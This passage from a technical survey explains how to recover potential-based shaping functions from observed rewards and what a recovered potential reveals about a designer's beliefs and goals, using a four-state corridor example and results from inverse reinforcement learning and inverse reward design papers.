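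A learner may also know that most task rewards are zero without knowing which ones. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) presents a method that applies here, although it was meant to make reward functions easier for people to inspect. The method adds potential-based shaping to a given reward and adjusts the potential to minimize the average absolute reward. If this removes the designer's shaping, the fitted potential is the negative of the designer's.

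They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. They shaped this reward separately with the Manhattan distance to the goal, its negative, and a random potential. In all three cases, the method produced something close to the original reward. It also worked in a second grid, where the original reward was dense and favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

However, the reward with the smallest average absolute value may not be the sparsest, and the corridor shows how this could mislead. The true task reward has one entry of 1 and eleven zeros, so its absolute values add up to 1. Shaping it with V* gives eight small penalties whose absolute values add up to 0.93, so the method would rank the shaped reward above the true one. Treating the shaped reward as the task reward would mean attributing potentials of about −0.46, −0.51, 0 and 0 to the designer.

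Counting the non-zero entries would avoid this error, but the count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Jenner and Gleave also tried the average of log(1 + |r|), where r is the reward. This measure penalises many small rewards more heavily relative to one large one. In the corridor, it totals 0.69 for the true reward and 0.88 for the V*-shaped one, so it ranks them correctly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes sparsity in a harder setting, where only a policy is available.

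### Task rewards that depend only on the current state

Suppose instead that the task reward can be anything, as long as it depends only on the state the learner is leaving. Then R'(s, a, s') = R(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If the learner can reach either x or y from s, the difference between the two rewards is

γ(Φ(x) − Φ(y)),

because everything that depends on s cancels. From state 2 of the corridor, moving right pays 0.51 and moving left pays −0.057. The difference is 0.567, and dividing by 0.9 gives Φ(3) − Φ(1) = 0.63.

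The learner can thus compare the potentials of any states that can follow the same state. If these comparisons connect all states, they determine the potential up to an additive constant. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call this requirement the decomposability condition in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and the condition holds if a chain of links connects every pair of states.

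*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how easily the condition can fail. If a task only alternates between states A and B, no state leads to both, so they are not linked. The same happens in a grid coloured like a checkerboard if every action moves the learner to an adjacent cell. Every move then changes the colour of the learner's cell, so the learner can never compare a white cell with a black one. Adding an action that lets the learner stay in place fixes both examples.

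The corridor would meet the condition even without its stay action, because bumping into the wall in state 1 links states 1 and 2. If the learner could neither stay nor bump into the wall, states 1, 3 and the goal would form one linked group and states 2 and 4 another. The designer could then raise the potentials of states 2 and 4 by any amount b. The total rewards would stay the same if a state-only task reward fell by 0.9b in states 1 and 3 and rose by b in states 2 and 4.

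Fu and colleagues needed the condition for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learner, while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. The classifier's score has the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h a potential. If training reaches its ideal end point in a deterministic task, this score equals the expert's advantage, r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s). (V* here includes a bonus for acting randomly.) The advantage is itself a shaped reward, with V* as the potential, so separating g from h is the same problem as separating R from F.

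They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and the task is decomposable, g equals the true reward and h equals V*, each up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that if h is too high by c, g is too high by (1 − γ)c. The corridor's rewards would allow the same shift, but the goal has a potential of zero and is linked to the other states, so c is fixed.

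In an experiment with randomly generated tasks of 16 states and four actions, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage instead. A larger test used a simulated four-legged robot, two of whose legs were later disabled. Training the damaged robot on the recovered state-only reward gave a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. Fu and colleagues write that the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability. The *Primer* could not determine whether the condition holds for standard benchmarks such as Atari games and simulated robots.

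The assumption of a state-only reward can also be wrong without any sign of it in the data. It is wrong in the corridor, where the task gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal from state 4 and nothing for staying in state 4. A learner that makes the assumption anyway will replace the goal reward with a penalty, calculating a task reward of −0.111 for every step and potentials of −0.841, −0.811, −0.211 and −0.111. These values reproduce all twelve rewards exactly. The differences between the potentials are correct, but all four potentials are too low by 1.11.

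### Random transitions

Random transitions make it harder to infer rewards from behaviour, because an expert's choices depend only on the average over possible next states. Some changes to the potential have, in each state, the same expected value at the next step for every action. The lecture note replaces decomposability with the condition that any such change must be the same in every state. Otherwise, the potential is not identifiable up to a constant.

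*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead, using an argument in which γ approaches 1. Its counterexample to decomposability has three states, where the middle one leads to all three with equal probability and the outer two lead only to themselves. This links all three states, but averages over next states do not determine the potential.

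A learner that sees the reward of each transition does not have this problem. In the three-state example, leaving the middle state several times produces three different rewards, one for each next state, and their differences reveal the differences in potential. A weaker assumption is also enough. If the task reward depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome, the rewards for different outcomes of the same action differ only because of the potential. In the 1999 grid, where a move sometimes goes in a random direction, repeatedly trying to go north from one cell would let a learner compare the potentials of all neighbouring cells. This comparison is impossible in a deterministic task, where each action has only one outcome.

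### Missing and noisy rewards

A learner finds out nothing about states it never enters or leaves. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is also free to vary on state-action pairs that the expert never visits. When the shaping reward F is visible, less information is often lost. If Φ(s) is known, a single step from s to s' gives Φ(s') = (F + Φ(s))/γ, even if the learner never leaves s'. But a run from state 1 to state 4 that stops before the goal gives only three equations for four potentials, so a loop or a terminal state has to supply the fourth equation.

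Time limits cause a milder version of this. The experiments in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* use γ = 0.99 and stop after 324 steps without treating the last state as terminal. The discounted sum therefore still contains the last state's potential, multiplied by γ³²⁴, which is about 0.04. Ignoring that term causes an error of at most 4% of the largest potential.

Small errors in the rewards matter most when the potential is calculated from the reward for staying put, because dividing by 1 − γ magnifies them. Rounding the corridor's rewards to two decimal places changes the reward for staying in state 1 from −0.027 to −0.03, which changes the calculated potential from 0.27 to 0.30. The shaping rewards on the path from state 1 to the goal are 0, 0.51, 0 and −1. Rounding doesn't change these, so the potential calculated from them is still exactly 0.27.

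With γ = 0.99, estimating a state's potential from the shaping reward for staying there multiplies errors by 100. If each observed shaping reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner would have to stay in the state 10,000 times to estimate its potential with a standard error of 0.1. It could get the same precision by averaging the discounted sums of shaping rewards over about 17 runs of 20 steps each, from that state to a terminal state.

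Errors are less regular in rewards that a model has learned from people or demonstrations. Jenner and Gleave applied their method to rewards learned in the same grids, from demonstrations with AIRL and from comparisons between behaviours with another method. The results remained noisy after preprocessing, and those from AIRL differed even more from the true reward. They concluded that the models had not simply learned a shaped version of the true reward. A potential recovered from such a reward would mix the shaping with the model's errors.

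### Rescaled rewards and changing potentials

Training software often rescales rewards to keep them a manageable size. The experiments in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* use such a normaliser. If the normaliser divides every reward by the same number k, all calculated potentials are too small by a factor of k. Their ratios are still correct, and the learner could calculate k from a known goal reward. If the scale changes during training, however, the learner cannot combine rewards from different times in one calculation unless it knows the scale at each step. If a normaliser instead subtracts a constant m from every reward, potentials calculated from the reward for staying in the same state are too high by m/(1 − γ).

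The potential may also change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* improves its potential throughout training. The shaping reward then combines the old potential of the current state with the new potential of the next one. For example, if the designer raises Φ(2) from 0.30 to 0.35 while the learner stays in state 2, the reward is 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.015. Someone who assumed a fixed potential would solve 0.9Φ(2) − Φ(2) = 0.015 and get Φ(2) = −0.15.

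### States the learner cannot observe

All these calculations assume that the learner knows its current state. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the agent moves through a walled 9 × 9 grid but sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around itself. One of the potentials is −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest path to the goal and B is that length at the start. The designers calculate it from the full map, so the reward contains information about walls the agent cannot see.

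When the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, the shaping reward is 0.01b/B, which is 0.01 at the start and 0.005 halfway to the goal. Anyone who could read that one reward and knew B could work out the remaining distance. The agent receives this reward, but its policy takes only the current view as input, so the reward affects the policy only through training. Even with the rewards, it may be impossible to build a table that assigns one potential to each view, because places at different distances from the goal can look identical.

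Sometimes the designer does not know the state either. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a reward machine, which divides a task into stages and tracks the agent's progress through them. When the signals that show progress are noisy, the agent has only a probability for each stage, and the paper defines the potential as the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by these probabilities. Only these averages can be recovered directly from the rewards. If two stages are always equally likely and the average is 0.5, their potentials may be 0 and 1, or both may be 0.5. To tell which, one would need rewards from times when the stages were not equally likely, and would need to know the probabilities at those times.

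## What a recovered potential says about the designer's beliefs

Suppose a learner has recovered the potential Φ and takes it to be the designer's estimate of the optimal value function V*. That estimate depends on what the designer wants, how the designer thinks the world works and how well the designer can plan. If a state has a surprisingly low potential, the designer may dislike it, may expect the next move to fail, or may have overlooked the way to the goal. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs a designer model, which is an assumption about how the designer chose the reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a general form of such a model, in which a person picks a roughly optimal option from a set of alternatives.

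*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Someone who knows that people tend to underestimate such work can distinguish these explanations, but a model in which people choose well except for random errors cannot.

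### From values to rewards

If the designer planned perfectly, Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task the designer had in mind. Suppose that the reward r in that task depends only on the state the learner is leaving. Then

Φ(s) = r(s) + γ max E[Φ(s')],

where the maximum runs over the actions in s. Solving for the reward gives the Bellman inversion:

r(s) = Φ(s) − γ max E[Φ(s')].

A learner that knows the dynamics, and assumes the designer knew them too, can calculate the right-hand side. If it sees the shaping reward F separately, it does not need to recover Φ first. Because F is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the implied reward is the negative of the highest expected shaping reward available in s.

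The mistaken corridor potential gives these results:

| State | Φ | Highest potential one step away | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 (by staying) | 0.10 |

State 4's potential of 1 fits a designer who wanted the learner to enter the goal for a reward of 1. It also fits a designer who wanted the learner to wait in state 4 for 0.1 per step, since 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The goal's potential of zero in the last row makes waiting seem better than finishing. But if the learner's reward already includes the goal reward, moving right from state 4 is worth exactly 1.00, and no further reward is needed to explain the potential.

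That leaves state 2, where the potential fits a designer who believes that each step from there carries a penalty of 0.51. The potential of state 1 is also too low, but this follows from the value of state 2, since 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. The inversion therefore traces the anomaly to state 2, while a comparison with V* shows errors in both states.

If rewards can also depend on the action, the inversion gives only an upper limit on each action's reward, and at least one action in each state must earn exactly its limit. In state 2, the limits are −0.51 for moving right, 0.03 for staying and 0.057 for moving left. The designer must then believe that moving right earns −0.51 or less, and it can earn less only if staying or moving left earns exactly its limit.

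Q-values would remove this ambiguity because they give a number for each action. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a paper on learning from demonstrations, proves that for a fixed policy each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. The proof uses values that include a bonus for acting randomly. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) similarly computes rewards from Q-values. For each observed transition, it subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the estimated Q-value, then trains a neural network to reproduce the result as a reward.

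However, these methods must first infer the Q-values from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that a reward calculated from Q-values always agrees with them, so the agreement does not show that it is the true reward. A learner that has recovered Φ starts from the designer's own values, but has only one number per state.

Small implied rewards also need careful interpretation, because they can reflect much larger errors in the designer's value estimates. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, that adding a constant C to a correct value function violates the Bellman equation by only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, a designer who overestimates every non-terminal state by 10 will appear, away from the end of the task, to believe in a reward of 0.1 per step.

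Rounding has a similar effect. The earlier rough guesses of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the corridor imply penalties of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.1. The designer probably just chose round numbers and did not believe in any of these penalties.

### From values to believed dynamics

The learner can also use the Bellman equation to infer from a potential what the designer expected to happen in a state. Suppose the learner knows that the corridor's only reward is the 1 for entering the goal, and assumes that the designer knew this too. Then the low potential of state 2 must come from what the designer expected to happen there.

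For example, the designer may have thought that moving right from state 2 succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the learner in place. Then

0.30 = 0.9 × [0.90p + 0.30(1 − p)],

which gives p = 1/18, or about 0.056. A designer who expects to need 18 attempts on average would write the same potential as one who believes in a cost of 0.51.

The equation determines only the average potential after the move, which must be 0.30 / 0.9, or about 0.333. Different ideas about what happens after a failed move lead to different success rates:

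| Believed result of a failed move | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| The learner stays in state 2 | 5.6% |
| The learner falls back to state 1 | 10% |
| The episode ends without a reward | 37% |

Each of the four states has three actions, and each action can lead to five places (the four states and the goal). Because the five probabilities add up to 1, four are independent for each action, which makes 48 in total. The potential constrains them with only four equations, plus upper limits on how good the other actions can be.

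Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) studied such constraints in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but their purpose was to find simple models that are still good enough for planning. If the reward is known, one policy and one value function give one equation per state. To determine all the transition probabilities, it is enough to have as many independent policies as actions and as many independent value functions as states.

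*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a medical example of inferring beliefs from a known aim. An agent wants to cure a patient and chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. As the probability of one value of that variable rises, the agent eventually switches treatments. At the switching point, both treatments must have the same expected result, which gives an equation for the agent's implicit estimates of their effects.

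Finally, the designer may have known both the reward and the dynamics and still made a mistake. Someone who works backwards from the goal might correctly calculate 1.00 and 0.90, write 0.30 instead of 0.81 for state 2, and then correctly multiply by 0.9 to get 0.27 for state 1. This produces the same four potentials, even though the designer has no unusual aim or belief.

### What a second task adds

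A potential for another task with the same dynamics could help separate these explanations. Suppose the goal reward doubles to 2 and the designer writes a new potential. The correct values of states 3 and 4 also double, to 1.8 and 2. The new potential's value at state 2 depends on why the first potential was so low.

| Explanation of the first potential | Expected potential of state 2 in the second task |
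|---|---|
| A cost of 0.51 in state 2 | 1.11 |
| A 1/18 chance of moving right | 0.60 |
| A mistake that does not recur | 1.62 |

A designer who always divides by three at this point would also write 0.60. The second task therefore distinguishes a fixed cost from a low chance of success, but not a mistaken belief from a planning mistake the designer repeats.

Doubling the goal reward also doesn't show what the designer expects after a failed move. It doubles every value under all three beliefs about failure, so the second potential is not independent of the first in Grimm and colleagues' sense. A better test would keep the original goal reward and add a reward of 0.02 for every step taken from state 1. The new potential of state 2 should be about 0.36 if the designer thinks a failed move leads back to state 1, but it should still be 0.30 if the designer thinks failure leaves the learner in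 place or ends the episode.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used several tasks in this way to infer people's beliefs from their actions. They assumed that people act almost optimally for the dynamics they believe in, even if the results look poor in the real world. Using a set of tasks with known rewards, they looked for believed dynamics that make the observed actions likely. Each task has its own Q-values, but all the tasks share the same dynamics.

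With only one task, the method can find a useless solution in which the person believes every action leads straight to the best possible state. Using more tasks makes such a solution harder to find, because the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes to those that some real action could produce from the same state. In simulations, both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate.

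They then used the inferred beliefs to learn rewards from simulated users who misunderstood the dynamics. Standard inverse reinforcement learning got these rewards wrong when it assumed the users knew the real dynamics, but could learn them accurately when it used the inferred dynamics instead. In a study with 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, the inferred dynamics also explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics. Their method can in principle infer beliefs without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

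### Reading the 1999 grid potential backwards

A literal reading of the distance-based potential Φ₀ from the 1999 grid experiments recovers the figure the designers had used for average progress per step. There is no discounting and each step has a reward of −1, so the best action must raise a correct potential by 1 on average. Φ₀ rises by 1.25 for each cell closer to the goal, so a rise of 1 per step corresponds to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 cells of progress.

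Even here, several beliefs would give 0.8. The designers may think that one move in five goes in a random direction, which is the true rule away from the edges. They may instead think that one move in five goes nowhere, or that one in ten goes backwards, since 0.9 − 0.1 is also 0.8.

The half-scale potential, 0.5Φ₀, rises by only 0.625 per cell. If it were a literal value estimate, the designers would have expected 1 / 0.625 = 1.6 cells of progress per step, which is impossible when a step covers at most one cell. A learner given the task reward must therefore reject that reading.

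The learner can then suppose that the potential is the designer's honest estimate multiplied by an unknown factor c. By the same calculation, the designer believes that the agent progresses 1.6c cells per step. Progress cannot exceed 1 cell per step, so c must be at most 0.625. A factor of 0.5 with a progress of 0.8 fits, but so does a factor of 0.25 with a progress of 0.4. If the learner assumes that the designer knew the real success rate, it can settle on 0.5. If it didn't know the reward, it could also explain the half-scale potential by supposing that the designer believed each step gives a reward of −0.5.

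The same caution applies to the full-scale Φ₀, where the believed progress is 0.8c. A very pessimistic designer using a factor of 0.5 would produce the same potential. But at c = 1 the believed progress exactly matches the real success rate, which is good evidence against this explanation because it would make the match a coincidence.

The rough potential for the earlier grid with flags rises by 10 with each flag and is constant in between. To rise by 1 per step on average, it would have to jump once every ten steps on average. Taken literally, the potential therefore implies that the learner has a 10% chance of collecting the next flag on every step, wherever it is. After the last flag the potential is −5, so the implied chance of reaching the goal is 20% per step.

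The designers knew that the flags had fixed positions, but they used only a coarse map of the task. If a learner's model of the designer does not allow for such simplifications, the learner will interpret them as beliefs about chance.

### What the errors reveal

Training may produce more accurate value estimates than the designer had. If it produces V* and the potential Φ is an unscaled value estimate, V* − Φ is the designer's error in each state. The pattern of these errors may suggest what the designer overlooked.

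Suppose a grid has no random moves, each step gives a reward of −1, and the designer measures distance to the goal as if there were no walls. If a wall turns a distance of 4 cells into a walk of 10, the true value is −10, the potential is −4 and the difference is −6. The potential is wrong only where a wall blocks the direct route, and the size of the error is the number of steps the detour adds.

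The Bellman inversion gives a different result for the same wall. In a cell against the wall where no possible move leads closer to the goal, the learner keeps its potential highest by bumping into the wall and staying in place, so the implied reward is zero instead of −1. It is more likely that the designer overlooked the wall than that they don't mind the learner wasting time there, especially if the implied reward is zero all along the wall.

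A limited planning horizon makes the potential change abruptly at a certain distance from the goal. If the designer of a corridor task looks only two moves ahead and assigns zero to anything further away, the potentials are 0, 0, 0.90 and 1.00. The inversion implies a penalty of 0.81 in state 2 if the dynamics are known, or, if the rewards are known, that the designer believes the agent cannot get from state 2 to state 3.

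Adding a fifth state between state 4 and the original goal would show whether the designer has a short horizon or believes there is a barrier between states 2 and 3. A short-sighted designer would give state 3 a potential of zero, while one who believes in the barrier would give it 0.81. Moving the goal to the left end of the four-state corridor would not distinguish them, because both would give states 1 to 4 potentials of 1.00, 0.90, 0 and 0.

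Some people neglect the future more gradually. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) represents short-sightedness as a discount factor that is too low. A corridor designer who used 0.5 instead of 0.9 would write potentials of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the learner assumes the designer used 0.9, it will infer penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in states 1 to 3. One mistaken discount factor explains all three penalties, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might well find it. Rawat and Rust include the discount factor, rewards and beliefs about transitions among the things economists try to infer from choices.

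The coarse potential for the flags differs from V* in a repeating pattern. If each of the five subgoals takes ten steps, V* − Φ is −5 at the start of a section, rises to 4 just before the next flag, and then drops back to −5. The potential is therefore too optimistic in the first half of each section and too pessimistic in the second, which suggests that the designer used an average for the whole section.

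*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) looked for errors in an agent's internal model by studying how it searches for food. In experiments, the parameters that best explained the agent's behaviour closely matched its true parameters. The method can also test for a false belief about the task's structure, such as that two independent food sources are connected, but only if one of the candidate models includes that belief. Similarly, a learner can attribute an error to the designer ignoring a wall only if its model of the designer allows for this.

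Errors can even make the designer's aims easier to see. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people deviate from rational behaviour carries extra information about what they want, provided the observer models the deviation correctly. For example, suppose falling into a hazard carries a penalty of 1, and the real chance of falling in from a nearby state is 1%. An accurate designer lowers the potential of that state by about 0.01, which noise may hide. A designer who thinks the chance is 20% lowers it by about 0.2. A learner that models this exaggeration correctly can estimate the penalty more precisely, but one that assumes an accurate designer will overestimate it twentyfold.

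All of this requires the learner to know V*, and watching a few successful runs may not be enough to learn it. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) considers losses caused partly by an agent's decision procedure and partly by errors in its world model. It proves that an observer may be unable to tell how much each contributed, even with unlimited observations of the agent and full knowledge of its world model and decision procedure, because the results of actions the agent never tries can remain unknown. For the same reason, a learner that has never tried a shortcut cannot tell whether the designer was wrong to value it.

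### Inferring aims and beliefs together

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) estimated rewards and dynamics jointly instead of assuming that one was known. They reasoned that an expert's behaviour depends on both and so contains information about both. In an artificial task and a test of transfer to a new task, their method estimated rewards and dynamics more accurately and needed less data.

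In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) allowed the expert's internal model to differ from reality. They found that actions alone cannot distinguish a truly high reward from an overly optimistic model of the dynamics. This is the corridor's problem with the signs reversed. They added a prior (a starting assumption about which explanations are more likely) that favours experts with accurate models, and a parameter λ controls its strength. They say this reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

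In the corridor, the learner would use their prior to compare the designer's supposed beliefs with the moves it observes. If λ is 1, each successful move from state 2 to state 3 lowers the odds that the designer believed the success rate was 1/18, rather than 1, by a factor of 18. After a few such moves, the learner will strongly favor the cost of 0.51. But this preference comes from the assumption that the designer's beliefs are accurate. If the designer has never seen the corridor in operation, the learner's successful moves are not evidence of what the designer believed.

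The harm from a wrong assumption depends on how wrong it is. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* gives an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, based on how much the person's real policy differs from the assumed one. For mistaken beliefs about dynamics, it also shows that this difference grows at most in proportion to the mistake. The corridor shows a similar effect for potentials. The last column is the cost a learner would infer if it assumed the designer expected every move to work.

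| Success rate the designer believes in | Potential of state 2 | Cost the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.801 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.736 | 0.074 |
| 5.6% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Mild pessimism hardly matters here because the learner can quickly try again.

Even an exact model of the designer's beliefs may leave some aims undetermined. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls a model of the beliefs of people who give feedback on AI behaviour complete if any two rewards that would lead to the same feedback also give the same returns for the behaviour itself. In the corridor, knowing the designer's beliefs about the dynamics is enough if rewards depend only on the state, because the potential then determines the reward. If rewards also depend on the action, different rewards can lead to the same potential, and some of them give different returns to the same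 policy.

The most general approach would be to infer the designer's whole way of planning as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They described a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

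Preferring simpler explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. It is also about as simple to suppose that the person has the opposite aims and pursues them as badly as possible as to suppose that they pursue their actual aims well. The same argument applies to potentials, because a designer might write 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 whatever the task. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how people plan that does not come from the data.

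Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions of this kind on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, assuming either that the rewards for some tasks were known or that the planning was close to optimal. Learning how people planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would have to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

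## Whether shaping reveals the designer's true objective

The task reward R may differ from what the designer wants. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target may want it to avoid lava but not have thought of lava when writing the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Under the paper's model of the designer, a potential adds nothing to that evidence. A potential does add evidence if the designer chose it to help a learner with limited abilities.

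### Inverse reward design

In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The maps she has in mind contain no lava, so the robot would behave the same way on them with or without a penalty for lava. Therefore, a robot that knows which maps she considered should not conclude from the missing penalty that she doesn't mind lava.

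The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. The likelihood of the given reward is

P(R_given | R_true) ∝ exp(β E[R_true(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | R_given).

Its terms have the following meanings:

- **ξ** is a trajectory, the course of one run, and R_true(ξ) is its total reward under the designer's true objective.
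- **π(ξ | R_given)** is the designer's prediction of how the robot will behave in training with the given reward. The model assumes she expects a roughly optimal robot, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total given reward.
- **E** is the average over the predicted trajectories.
- **β** measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If it is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks one of the best available.

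To turn this into a probability, the robot divides by Z(R_true), the sum of the same exponential over all rewards the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's updated belief about the true reward:

P(R_true | R_given) ∝ exp(β E[R_true(ξ)]) / Z(R_true) × P(R_true).

The last factor is the robot's prior over true rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell instead of the terrain type, and the designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot planned for the worst case among the plausible true rewards. It avoided lava that a robot maximizing the designer's reward as written would cross, although all methods did worse when a classifier trained without lava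 first labelled the terrain. The same caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

### Why the potential drops out

Suppose the designer writes R + F instead of R, every run starts in state s₀, and every run ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero. Shaping then lowers the return of every trajectory by Φ(s₀), so the designer's prediction becomes

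π(ξ | R + F) ∝ exp(R(ξ) − Φ(s₀)) = exp(−Φ(s₀)) × exp(R(ξ)).

The factor exp(−Φ(s₀)) is the same for all trajectories, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The designer therefore predicts the same behaviour with R + F as with R. For every possible true objective, R + F and R then have the same expected true reward and the same likelihood, so both give the robot the same posterior.

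This derivation works with or without discounting. The original model has no discounting and stops after a fixed number of steps, so the robot may end in a non-terminal state. That state's potential then remains in the total, so the result holds only if all runs end with the same potential.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result for the features from which they calculate rewards. Adding the same constant to the features of every trajectory doesn't change the posterior. In their proof, the constant changes the true reward and cancels against Z. With shaping, the constant changes the given reward and cancels earlier, in the designer's prediction of behaviour.

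Under the Bellman inversion, the corridor potential of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 could indicate that the designer believes leaving state 2 carries a penalty of 0.51. In inverse reward design, however, a designer is exactly as likely to write this potential as to write none, whether or not they believe the penalty exists. The potential therefore cannot help the robot decide whether to take a detour around state 2 if it later finds one.

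In one of the paper's approximations, the robot solves the training task with the given reward, then treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. The first step discards any information in the potential, because the behaviour is the same for all potentials.

Even if the posterior is unchanged, the robot may plan badly. Its plausible true rewards may include both R and a shaped version of R, since both explain the designer's choice equally well. The paper compares two kinds of worst-case planning, in which the robot finds the worst plausible reward either for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Planning step by step was substantially more robust in the tests, but shaping can mislead it.

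Suppose the robot is in state 3 of the corridor and is uncertain whether the reward is the original task reward or the same reward shaped with a potential of 5 in state 4 and zero elsewhere. Going right is optimal under both. Moving to state 4 earns 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. Entering the goal from there earns 1 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one. The step-by-step planner uses the lower reward for each move, 0 and then −4, so it stays in state 3 forever. A planner that considers whole trajectories goes right, because the discounted total from state 3 is 0.9 under both rewards.

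### A designer who expects a limited learner

The potential cancels out because the designer expects a robot that plans well over whole runs. But designers usually add shaping because the learner cannot yet plan that well. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2010), whose work Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on, described a designer who chooses an agent's reward and judges the outcome by a separate fitness function. They observed that the best reward for an agent with limited abilities may differ from the fitness function. Inverse reward design instead attributes the difference to the designer's mistakes.

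We can combine the two ideas by including a limited learner in the likelihood. Suppose the designer of the corridor wants the learner to reach the goal from state 1, but expects it to compare only immediate rewards and to choose at random when they are equal. The next table gives the expected true return for four potentials, including one with the correct values of states 3 and 4 swapped.

| Potentials of states 1 to 4 | Return with an optimal learner | Return with the limited learner |
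|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.278 |
| 0.729, 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 (V*) | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 0.729, 0.81, 1.00, 0.90 (swapped) | 0.729 | 0 |
| 0.27, 0.30, 0.90, 1.00 (mistaken) | 0.729 | 0.729 |

If β is 10, this designer is about 91 times as likely to choose V* as to choose no shaping, and about 1,500 times as likely as to choose the swapped potential. Seeing the swapped potential would therefore be strong evidence that the designer wanted the learner to stop in state 3 or was wrong about the order of the states.

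V* and the mistaken potential are still equally likely, because both make going right the best immediate move in every state. A designer who expects this learner has no reason to make the values accurate. To learn about those values, an observer needs to assume that the designer also cared about their accuracy.

For example, a designer whose learner starts with value estimates of zero may want Φ to be close to V, the designer's own estimate of the optimal values. A simple model of this preference is

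P(Φ | V) ∝ exp(−λ Σ |V(s) − Φ(s)|),

where the sum runs over the non-terminal states and λ measures how strongly the expected gain in speed influences the choice. The absolute differences between V* and the mistaken potential add up to 0.969. Suppose the designer chose between only these two, and an observer sees the mistaken one. With λ = 1, this choice is 2.6 times as likely from a designer who believes those values as from one who believes V*. With λ = 5, it is about 127 times as likely, and with λ = 0 it provides no evidence at all.

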